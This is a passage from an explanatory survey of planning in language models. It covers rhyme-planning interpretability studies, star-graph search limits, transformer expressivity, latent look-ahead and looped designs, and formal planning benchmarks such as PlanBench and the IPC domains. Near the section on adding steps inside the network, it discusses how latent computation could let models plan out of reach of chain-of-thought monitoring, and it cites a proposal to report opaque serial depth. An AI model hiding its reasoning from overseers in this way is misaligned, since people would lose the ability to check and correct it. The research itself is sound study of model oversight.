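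and added v to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. One first line ended with "a bird's wing", and Gemma2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Researchers measured backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then letting the model complete the second line. If the line's earlier words prepare for the rhyme, the model should produce a word with the right sound more often than chance, even without the first line. "Bathed in a golden", for example, strongly suggests "light". All the models beat chance, and lines written under steering scored about as well as normal ones. In a similar experiment with questions, steering a model from one answer to another also changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

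Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, although Haiku's plan seemed to be located there.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied this difference using probes and activation patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Their probes predicted a token eight places ahead in ordinary text no better than a guess based on word frequency, but the same kind of probe did far better in couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. The signal at the line break was stronger in larger models in all three families.

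For the patching, Ma and Rui used pairs of poems whose first lines differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from one poem into the other at a single token, in all layers at once, and counted how often the second line ended with the other poem's rhyme. Each figure comes from 100 lines.

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
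| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma used the information at the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that around layer 30, the last word stops affecting the rhyme and the line break starts to affect it. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the route through these heads changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, compared with 63 per cent for the best single-layer patch of the whole line break. A probe could also read rhyme information at the line break in the other large models, but that information had almost no effect on what they wrote. The 100 lines came from only five pairs of poems, so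 the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the models is very large.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also found no sign of a rhyme planned at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Inserting a word's feature at the line break usually made the model start the new line with that word, without changing the rhyme. Jacopin searched for features by the word they promote, which could miss a plan in another form. But replacing the entire state at the line break changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

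### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, so any model that can rhyme has to use it. If a researcher changes the activations there from "wing" to something like "light", the model may look back when it reaches the end of the next line and find a different sound. A model that improvises would do this too, just as it would if someone had edited the poem. Successful steering at the last word of the first line is therefore weak evidence of planning by itself.

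The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own. Any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere, and if it controls the ending, the model has stored the rhyme before starting the line. The model may still not have chosen a word. In Gemma-3-27B, the patch might transfer only the sound of "fear", and the model might choose "appear" later. Haiku provides stronger evidence of an early word choice, because the features there represent particular words and change the middle of the line.

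The studies also test backward planning differently. Hanna and Ameisen steered their models towards a new rhyme, removed the last word of the resulting line, and had them complete it with the steering still on. They then did the same with the original line, which the models had written for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared about equally often in both, so the earlier words in the steered line didn't seem to have been chosen to lead to it. But steering itself pushes a model towards the new sound, and many lines can end in a word with that sound, so a little preparation might make no measurable difference. Maar and colleagues removed all information about the rhyme except the line itself, so a single helpful word such as "golden" could raise the score.

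Their results are compatible if small models prepare the last few words of a line but don't choose an ending before they start the line. The results for articles are compatible in a similar way. Maar and colleagues looked for any shift between "a" and "an" and found one in every model, while Hanna and Ameisen measured how often the model got "an" right.

Nainani and colleagues use the strictest test. Suppressing a feature must change the next token, change at least one later token before the goal word, and remove the goal word from the output. They count only features that correspond to a specific word, so a model that had prepared for a sound without choosing a word would fail.

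Size explains only some of the remaining differences. Llama-3 70B shows no causal effect at the line break, while Gemma2 9B does, and Ma and Rui don't know what sets the Gemma models apart. Anthropic's models are the only ones in which researchers have redirected a whole line through a specific word at the line break, and outsiders can't check those results because the models are closed.

### Continuations the model does not use

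Rhyme studies usually follow a single goal word. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked more broadly at how far ahead a model's activations carry information, and whether they also contain information about correct answers that the model doesn't give. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and measured the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another:

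I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

If A and B are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b) and the result is 0. If each has two equally likely values and they always match, the result is log 2, or one bit.

How far ahead the information reached depended on the task. In an artificial grammar, where local rules determine what comes next, it was mostly about the next token. In path-finding problems, which require more foresight, the activations before the answer also carried information about later steps. Training a model to predict several tokens at once made the information reach only slightly further ahead.

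Some path-finding problems had two correct routes. After the model had given one, the researchers checked how much information its earlier activations contained about the other. The activations preserved information about the unused route, in amounts that varied with the task's difficulty and the model's quality.

This is not yet evidence that the model weighs the alternatives. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that an unused route may be readable for several reasons. The model may have worked out where the route leads, or it may have represented only the map, from which the route can be inferred. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues likewise don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They measured it without changing the activations, so the results can't show whether the unused route affected the model's choice.

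### A goal without a comparison

Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line is look-ahead, and writing a line that leads to it is working towards a goal. Planning in the full sense would also require the model to predict how the line would turn out with each possible ending and choose the better one. Haiku had two candidates active at the line break, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote towards "habit". But removing an option doesn't show why Haiku originally chose "rabbit". The word fits the sound of "grab it" and goes with "carrot", and these associations could favour it without any prediction of the line.

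Applied to rhyme, the test suggested for the invented two-move game would leave both "rabbit" and "habit" active and change only what the model predicts would follow from one of them. If the model now predicted a clumsy line leading to "rabbit", and it chooses by comparing outcomes, it should switch to "habit" before writing the line's first word. None of the rhyme studies tried this. The experiment would be difficult because researchers would first have to find where the model represents the quality of a line it hasn't written.

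One of the programming tasks shows that a model can have competing goals and produce the wrong one. The task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction training had active features for the "2" in this formula, but also for the minus sign in an incorrect formula, 1 + 2(n − 1), and it wrote the incorrect one. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign goal, the model wrote the correct formula.

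For a three-layer pyramid, the correct formula gives 10 and the wrong one gives 5. A planner that tried both would have detected the difference, but doing so takes several steps of arithmetic, and a model can do only a limited number of steps without writing them down.

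## How many steps a language model can plan without writing them down

To measure how far ahead a language model can plan in one forward pass, researchers need problems that require a known number of steps and have no shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) proposed the star graph, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central starting point. The model has to find the path from the start to a target at the end of one branch.

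Take a star with three branches of three points each. The start is 7, and the branches are 2–9–4, 5–1–8 and 3–6–0. The model doesn't see the branches, only a shuffled list of connections:

1–8, 7–3, 2–9, 7–5, 6–0, 9–4, 7–2, 5–1, 3–6

If the target is 8, the first step should be to 5. But 2, 3 and 5 all look alike from the start, since each has one connection to 7 and one leading outwards. The surest way to choose is to work backwards:

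1. The only connection that contains 8 is 1–8, so the path reaches 8 from 1.
2. The other connection that contains 1 is 5–1, so the path reaches 1 from 5.
3. The other connection that contains 5 is 7–5, and 7 is the start, so the first step is to 5.

Without looking ahead, a model can only guess among the three branches, and will be right a third of the time. Each extra point on a branch adds one step. Tracing back from 8 is look-ahead but not full planning, because it never examines the other two branches. A network could also compare alternatives by following all three branches outwards at once and checking which one reaches 8.

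### A shortcut that hides the problem

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to write the whole path, here 7, 5, 1, 8. In ordinary next-token training, a network predicts each token after seeing the correct earlier ones. When it has to predict 1, it has already seen 5, so it only needs to look up the connection 5–1. The same kind of lookup works for every later point. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

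Once a network has learned the cheat, it has only the first point left to learn, which is the one that requires tracing the path. The researchers trained a small transformer, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on up to 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, all three found the right path about as often as they would have by guessing. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first point, the networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, even if it was the wrong one.

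The task is easy. Networks trained to write the path backwards, from the target to the start, solved it because each point then determines the next. A few networks also succeeded on easier graphs when the researchers hid the earlier points during training, so the networks could not use them to predict the next one.

### Deep search learned from mixed examples

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) got a much better result from a transformer with only six layers. They used a wider range of graphs, with up to 41 points, and asked the model only for the next point on the way to the target. They spread the training examples evenly over search depths from 1 to 20 steps and constructed them so that simple rules of thumb would fail. After 883 million examples, the model was nearly perfect at every depth.

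Six layers are enough for 20 steps because the network searches from all points at once rather than following a path one step at a time. Saparov and colleagues found this by tracing which attention connections affected the network's answers. The activations for each point record which other points it can reach. If one layer records that A reaches B and that B reaches C, the next layer can record that A reaches C. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

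The training examples mattered a great deal. A network trained on ordinary random graphs, where deep searches are rare, did badly even at five steps. Another network, trained on searches up to 12 steps deep, also managed 13 and 14 steps but nothing deeper. Training became less likely to succeed as the graphs grew, and making the network bigger didn't help.

### The limit for language models

These results seem to conflict, since one study found no look-ahead and the other found 20 steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) explains the difference by arguing that a network may be able to carry out a strategy that it cannot discover in training. Saparov's mixture of depths lets a network learn short searches first and then extend them.

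To test discovery alone, Xu and colleagues trained each model on star graphs of a single depth. The model had to output only the first point, so the Clever Hans cheat was useless, and there were no easier problems to start from. They scored the models with

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of branches. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. An accuracy of 70 per cent gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

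| Model | Examples of the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | 100,000 in training | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 in training | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 in training | 4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10,000 in training | 4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2,000 in training | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 in training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 3 in the prompt | 7 |

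GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three points each (31 points in total) but failed on graphs with two branches of six (13 points), so the size of the graph doesn't explain the limit. Larger models did better on graphs with many branches than on graphs with long branches.

Training runs either succeeded almost completely or failed. A model first learned to name some neighbour of the start, which is no more accurate than guessing. Then it either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or, in the small transformer's case, began to memorise its training graphs. At five steps, Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four or five branches but stayed at chance with two, three or ten. Two branches should be no harder than four, so luck probably affects whether a model learns the strategy. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples, and Xu and colleagues can't rule out that more would help.

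The figure for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, isn't directly comparable, because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune it. A model counts as reaching a depth if it clearly beats chance for at least one number of branches, so GPT-5.4's seven steps don't mean it succeeds reliably at that depth. With three solved examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, and it was no better than chance at eight. Without examples it reached only five steps. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the current limit may be higher.

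### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

Models trained only on five-step problems also beat chance on problems of up to eight steps, though less reliably as the number of steps increased. Yet models trained on six, seven or eight steps never beat chance. Models of this kind can evidently carry out a search of that length, but they didn't learn to do it from training on problems that long.

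The likely reason is that training doesn't reward partial progress. Suppose a network has to choose one of four operations for each step, and a single wrong choice turns the answer into a guess. There are 4³ = 64 possible three-step strategies, 1,024 with five steps and 65,536 with eight. If the network can practise on one-step problems, then two-step ones, and so on, it can learn one choice at a time and needs at most 4 × 8 = 32 attempts to learn all eight steps. Real training doesn't try combinations one by one, but Bachmann and Nagarajan use the same kind of count to argue that learning from the first point alone can take exponentially long.

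Writing the steps down removes this difficulty. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path back from the target, so that each step was checked against the training data. After only about 20 training updates, the Qwen models solved graphs with branches of 20 points. The researchers also taught the small transformer to write the steps, then removed them from its training examples one at a time. On graphs with two branches, it learned to solve six-step problems without writing anything, twice the depth it had reached without this training. With three or more branches, it still failed beyond three steps.

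A model's ability to carry out a strategy is also limited. Ninety-five per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were points on the correct branch. In the example above, such an answer would be 1 instead of 5, as if the model had traced the path back from 8 but stopped a step early.

The five-step limit comes from artificial training. The text that language models learn from mixes easy and hard problems, as Saparov's examples did, so a model might build up longer strategies from it. GPT-5.4 is better evidence of how often that happens, because its skill came from ordinary training and three examples. It got a little further than the fine-tuned models, but not close to 20 steps.

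Xu and colleagues see the limit as good news for safety researchers who monitor models by reading their chain of thought, because a model that can't plan far in its activations has to write down more of its planning. They acknowledge that star graphs are only one kind of problem, and that tasks such as programming offer hints that might let a model learn deeper strategies.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

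The limit on search in a single forward pass that Nwadike and colleagues describe rests on a result from complexity theory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, and with numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their gates include one that outputs whether most of its inputs are 1. Such circuits can get wider as the input grows but not deeper, so they can perform many operations at once but only a fixed number in sequence.

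Deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph is probably not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved this. As of August 2026, nobody even knew whether TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If the two classes were equal, a wide enough transformer could in principle solve every problem in P in one pass.

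The theory also concerns inputs that grow without limit, and it leaves plenty of room for graphs of ordinary size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer with d layers can decide whether two points are connected in any graph of n points, as long as

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ d

The brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, n can be 128, and with 80 layers, about 2.1 billion. The method repeatedly joins known paths, as Saparov's network does. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove a related result for networks that write out a search. With k layers, where k is at least 3, such a network can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before writing each step, so eight layers give 33 steps.

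The small transformer that stopped at three steps had eight layers, and versions with 16 or 32 did no better, so a shortage of layers probably doesn't explain the limit. But the proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and their constructions can require large amounts of other resources. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses n³ blank tokens as working space for a graph of n points, or about two million tokens for 128 points.

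Whether a transformer learns a general method for telling if two points in a graph are connected depends on its training examples. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) study a simplified transformer with L layers, which can handle graphs whose connected points are at most 3^L steps apart. They prove that it learns the general method if most of its training graphs are within that range. Graphs beyond that range push it towards a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has. In their experiments, standard transformers also learned the general method when the training graphs stayed within range.

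Merrill and Sabharwal found that depth matters in trained networks too. They trained transformers to keep track of five objects through a long series of shuffles. A network needed about five more layers to follow twice as many shuffles with 95 per cent accuracy. Doubling the width of a six-layer network let it follow only about seven more shuffles. The training data included the correct arrangement after every shuffle, so these networks could learn from short cases first, unlike those of Xu and colleagues.

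### How written steps extend the computation

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps in a chain of thought can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The transformer can, in effect, write down the output of one gate at each step.

A few written steps add little in theory. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer still can't solve anything outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with a simplified form of attention can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length. In the proof, the model imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The model writes a record of each move. To read a square of the tape,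 it looks back at its record of the machine's last visit to that square.

Written steps are thus more powerful than a single pass only if TC⁰ is smaller than P. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also cautions that proving transformers can use written steps this way doesn't show that they will learn to.

### Questions about facts

Star graphs are unlike most of what people ask language models, so researchers have also tested short chains of facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses what may be the simplest two-step question. The prompt gives three people's birth years, states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those others was born. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, barely beat the 33 per cent they would get by guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated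 text removed most of that advantage.

Leading commercial models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that they can link two or three facts from memory without writing anything in between, for example to give the birth year of a novel's author. Accuracy rose smoothly when the prompt contained meaningless filler tokens or repeated the question. Both let the model do more computation in parallel but don't add layers. The test can't fully rule out hidden reasoning in some models, which would inflate their scores.

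Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that the length of task models can handle without written reasoning, measured by how long people need for it, has been doubling about once a year. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research concludes that most of the gains since then came from written reasoning. Even the slow end of its estimate has models handling tasks of almost ten minutes without written reasoning by 2030.

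### Adding steps inside the network

Some designs let a network take more sequential steps without writing them down. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) run the network several times before it outputs a token. After each run, they feed its final activations back in as if they were another token. They train the first of these internal tokens to predict the next real token, the second to predict the one after, and so on. The internal tokens can all exchange information, so a prediction about a later token can change the prediction for an earlier one. In a Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell may allow 1 or 3, but if a later cell in the same row allows only 3, the first must be 1.

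A model trained with this latent look-ahead method solved 35.5 per cent of full-size Sudokus, compared with 12.5 per cent for standard training. A version that had extra blank tokens but didn't feed its activations back also scored 12.5 per cent, so the gain came from the additional sequential steps or the training on later tokens. The gain on mazes was small, from 18.5 to 21.5 per cent.

Looped transformers, also known as recurrent-depth models, run the same block of layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that one such network can decide whether two points are connected in a graph of any size. For a graph of n points, it uses 17 layers at the start, two that repeat ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and one at the end. A graph of 1,000 points takes ten repetitions, and a graph of 2,000 takes eleven. An ordinary transformer that wrote out the same small number of steps would remain within TC⁰. According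 to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers can also reproduce any deterministic computation that a chain of thought carries out in the same number of steps. These results concern what a looped network could do with suitable weights, and it might have the same trouble discovering a strategy as an ordinary one.

If such designs succeed, models could do more of their planning where nobody can read it. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way for AI companies to report this risk. It builds on a measure from Google DeepMind, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as written text. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits that chain, because each pass ends in a readable token. Each extra loop lengthens the chain, as does feeding activations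 back into the model without first turning them into something readable.

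## Language models on formal planning problems

Most language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have tested how well models plan this way on the formal problems used to compare planning programs. A computer can check every answer, so nobody has to judge whether a plan works or only sounds sensible.

### A problem with three blocks

A formal planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions. A state is the list of facts that are true at one moment. In Blocksworld, the most popular example, a hand moves blocks one at a time. In one such problem, block C starts on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

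Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts to the state and delete others. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | holding X | X on table, X clear, hand empty |
| Put down X | holding X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | holding X |
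| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |
| Stack X on Y | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |

If s is the current state, action a produces the state

s′ = (s − deleted(a)) ∪ added(a)

where ∪ combines two lists of facts. To check a plan, a program goes through the actions in order, confirms that the preconditions of each are true and updates the state. The plan is valid if every action is possible and the final state contains the goal.

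In the example, the hand can put B on C straight away, which achieves half of the goal. But A is then at the bottom of the pile, and the checker would reject "pick up A" because A isn't clear. A valid plan first unstacks C from A and puts C on the table, then stacks B on C and A on B, which takes six actions.

Researchers usually write these problems in a formal language called PDDL. Programs known as classical planners solve them by searching through possible states.

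### GPT-4 and the disguised blocks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned formal planning problems into a test for language models. It includes 600 Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks, which can be arranged in only 501 ways. Each prompt contains the rules in English, a solved example and a new problem. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 34.3 per cent of the problems.

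Any valid plan counted as correct in this test, even one with unnecessary steps. In one problem, the goal was to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4's plan passed even though it needlessly moved the red block to the table first.

PlanBench also tests skills that planning depends on. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a series of actions and asked for the resulting state, it was right 31.8 per cent of the time. It correctly judged whether a proposed plan would work 58.6 per cent of the time. A system that mispredicts the results of actions this often has little basis for comparing plans.

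A model may have learned from ordinary text how people stack blocks, so a correct plan doesn't show that it worked from the stated rules. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues tested this in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) by replacing the names of objects, actions and facts in the problems. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, because the rules stay the same. GPT-4's score fell from 34.3 per cent to 4.3 per cent when the new names were misleading words, and to 2 per cent when they were random strings. A worked example showing the state before and after every action raised the score with misleading words to 9 per cent, but barely changed the score with normal names.

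GPT-4 lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems when they were disguised, which suggests that it relied on familiar associations. A smaller decline would have been compatible with planning, because people would probably find the disguised problems harder too. Two results from older models support this interpretation. InstructGPT-3 did worse when the researchers replaced the example plan in the prompt with another, and GPT-3 still solved only about 20 per cent of the problems after training on 1,000 of them.

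### Kambhampati's case for outside verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a co-author of both studies, became the best-known advocate of the view that language models can't plan. The 2023 study divides planning into two parts. The first is knowing which actions are available and what they do, and models have learned a lot about this from the web. The second is selecting and ordering actions so that they don't interfere with one another, and models did this badly. Many impressive examples, such as wedding plans, need little of the second skill, and readers tend to forgive mistakes in them.

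Kambhampati argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that training a model on solved planning problems only turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory. The chess transformer trained on Stockfish's answers solved thousands of unfamiliar puzzles, so "retrieval" would have to be defined broadly to cover it too.

A language model can suggest plans even if it can't guarantee that they are correct. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues propose pairing the model with an outside verifier. The model writes a plan, the verifier reports any errors, and the model tries again until a plan passes. Valmeekam and colleagues found that such feedback improved GPT-4's results. They also gave the model's plans to a classical planner that repairs faulty plans. The planner needed fewer search steps when it started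 from these plans than from an empty or random plan.

Some researchers warn against using a person as the verifier when measuring a model's own ability, because someone who keeps pointing out errors may end up doing the planning.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, challenged this position. It had been trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Kambhampati's own group evaluated it in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), and *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as a significant improvement over earlier models. The next dispute was about how far the new ability would extend.

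### The Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as temporary space. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

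The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1, which uses extended reasoning, with V3, which does not. On easy puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well or better and wrote less. On harder ones, extended reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

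Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning. Critics replied that the test's design caused some of the failures.

One objection is that the models' output limit was too short for the answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. If a model rewrote the whole list after every move, it would run out at seven disks. Yet *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the models' performance fell sharply beyond about eight disks, although a single list for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. The limit therefore explains failures on the largest puzzles but probably not where the decline begins. The models also broke rules and repeated earlier positions, which are not signs that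 an answer was merely cut off.

The objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, is much stronger. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs. The puzzle has no solution with that boat and six or more pairs, so failing to solve those versions doesn't measure a model's ability.

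The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of planning, because a short, well-known procedure gives the right move at every step without comparing alternatives. It tests whether a model can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Errors compound here as they do in a robot's predictions. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects an error has an 8 per cent chance of completing the 255 moves for eight disks. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance is 77 per cent. A small error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help, which also suggests carrying out the steps was a large part of the difficulty.

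### Models that match classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used a harder test with few of these weaknesses. They took eight domains, or kinds of problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, which can be arranged in more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and some need plans of over 1,000 steps.

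Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or write a program to search for the answer. A program called VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners: LAMA, a standard reference, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won one of the competition's tracks. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings and repeated the test.

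| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu is small and, with only a single attempt, could be due to luck. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld problems with random names (39) than with normal ones (35). Using the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems, eight more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the improvement over earlier models is far too large to be chance. Disguising the names reduced GPT-4's successes by more than 90 per cent on much easier problems, but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 6 per cent.

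The totals hide large differences between domains, each with 45 problems:

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack | Serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 |
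| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 |

GPT-5 also did poorly in Rovers and Sokoban, where it solved 14 and 15 problems, and it solved 35 in Miconic. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as Childsnack and Spanner. Long plans may cause some of the failures, since Rovers and Miconic problems can need more than 1,000 actions. But length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 found a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps, and Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu in Blocksworld, where plans are also long.

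### How Gemini found its plans

Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it often solved Blocksworld problems by moving every block to the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This method solves any Blocksworld problem, including the three-block example, without comparing alternatives. It often wastes moves, but the test accepted any valid plan. The method is a compact rule of the kind that Chapman and Schoppers expected universal plans to exploit. A model using it must still accurately predict the state after each action, which GPT-4 usually failed to do.

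Sokoban has no comparably simple rule, and a planner has to avoid pushes that make a level unsolvable. Gemini's weak results there fit the idea that it does best when it has a reliable procedure to follow. Corrêa and colleagues describe its reasoning as a mixture of domain-specific strategies and general problem-solving, so one successful strategy in Blocksworld doesn't account for all 245 solutions. The written reasoning alone also doesn't show what determined the plan.

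Disguising names doesn't completely prevent a model from drawing on familiar problems. In its reasoning on the disguised tasks, Gemini consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. For example, it might recognise a grid on which an agent pushes objects as Sokoban.

The disguise reduced the number of problems Gemini solved by seven both in the four domains it identified (from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134). If Gemini had succeeded mainly by recalling known domains, it should have lost much more in the ones it didn't identify. The equal losses are good evidence that it can work from unfamiliar symbols and stated rules. The comparison isn't perfect, because the domains differ in difficulty and Gemini may have noticed similarities without writing them down.

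Gemini also wrote much more when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. The extra text may have helped it search, or just keep track of meaningless names.

### What the classical planners still offer

A classical planner runs on one processor core and typically solves these problems within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more time and energy than classical planners, even when they solve as many problems.

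There is also no guarantee that a plan the models write is valid, or that they will find a plan whenever one exists. VAL rejects invalid plans, but the user is then left without a plan. The study didn't test optimal planning, which requires the shortest possible plan. Corrêa and colleagues expect classical planners to keep a decisive advantage there.

These results contradict Kambhampati's claim that language models can't plan on their own, if planning means producing a correct plan for a new formal problem. The practical case for outside verifiers still holds, since even the best model failed on 115 of the 360 problems. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

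### Long software tasks

Formal problems have all their rules specified in advance, unlike most real work. METR, a research non-profit, measures how well AI agents complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each agent is a language model connected to a program that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions.

METR times skilled people on each task and then estimates how an agent's chance of success p depends on the human time t:

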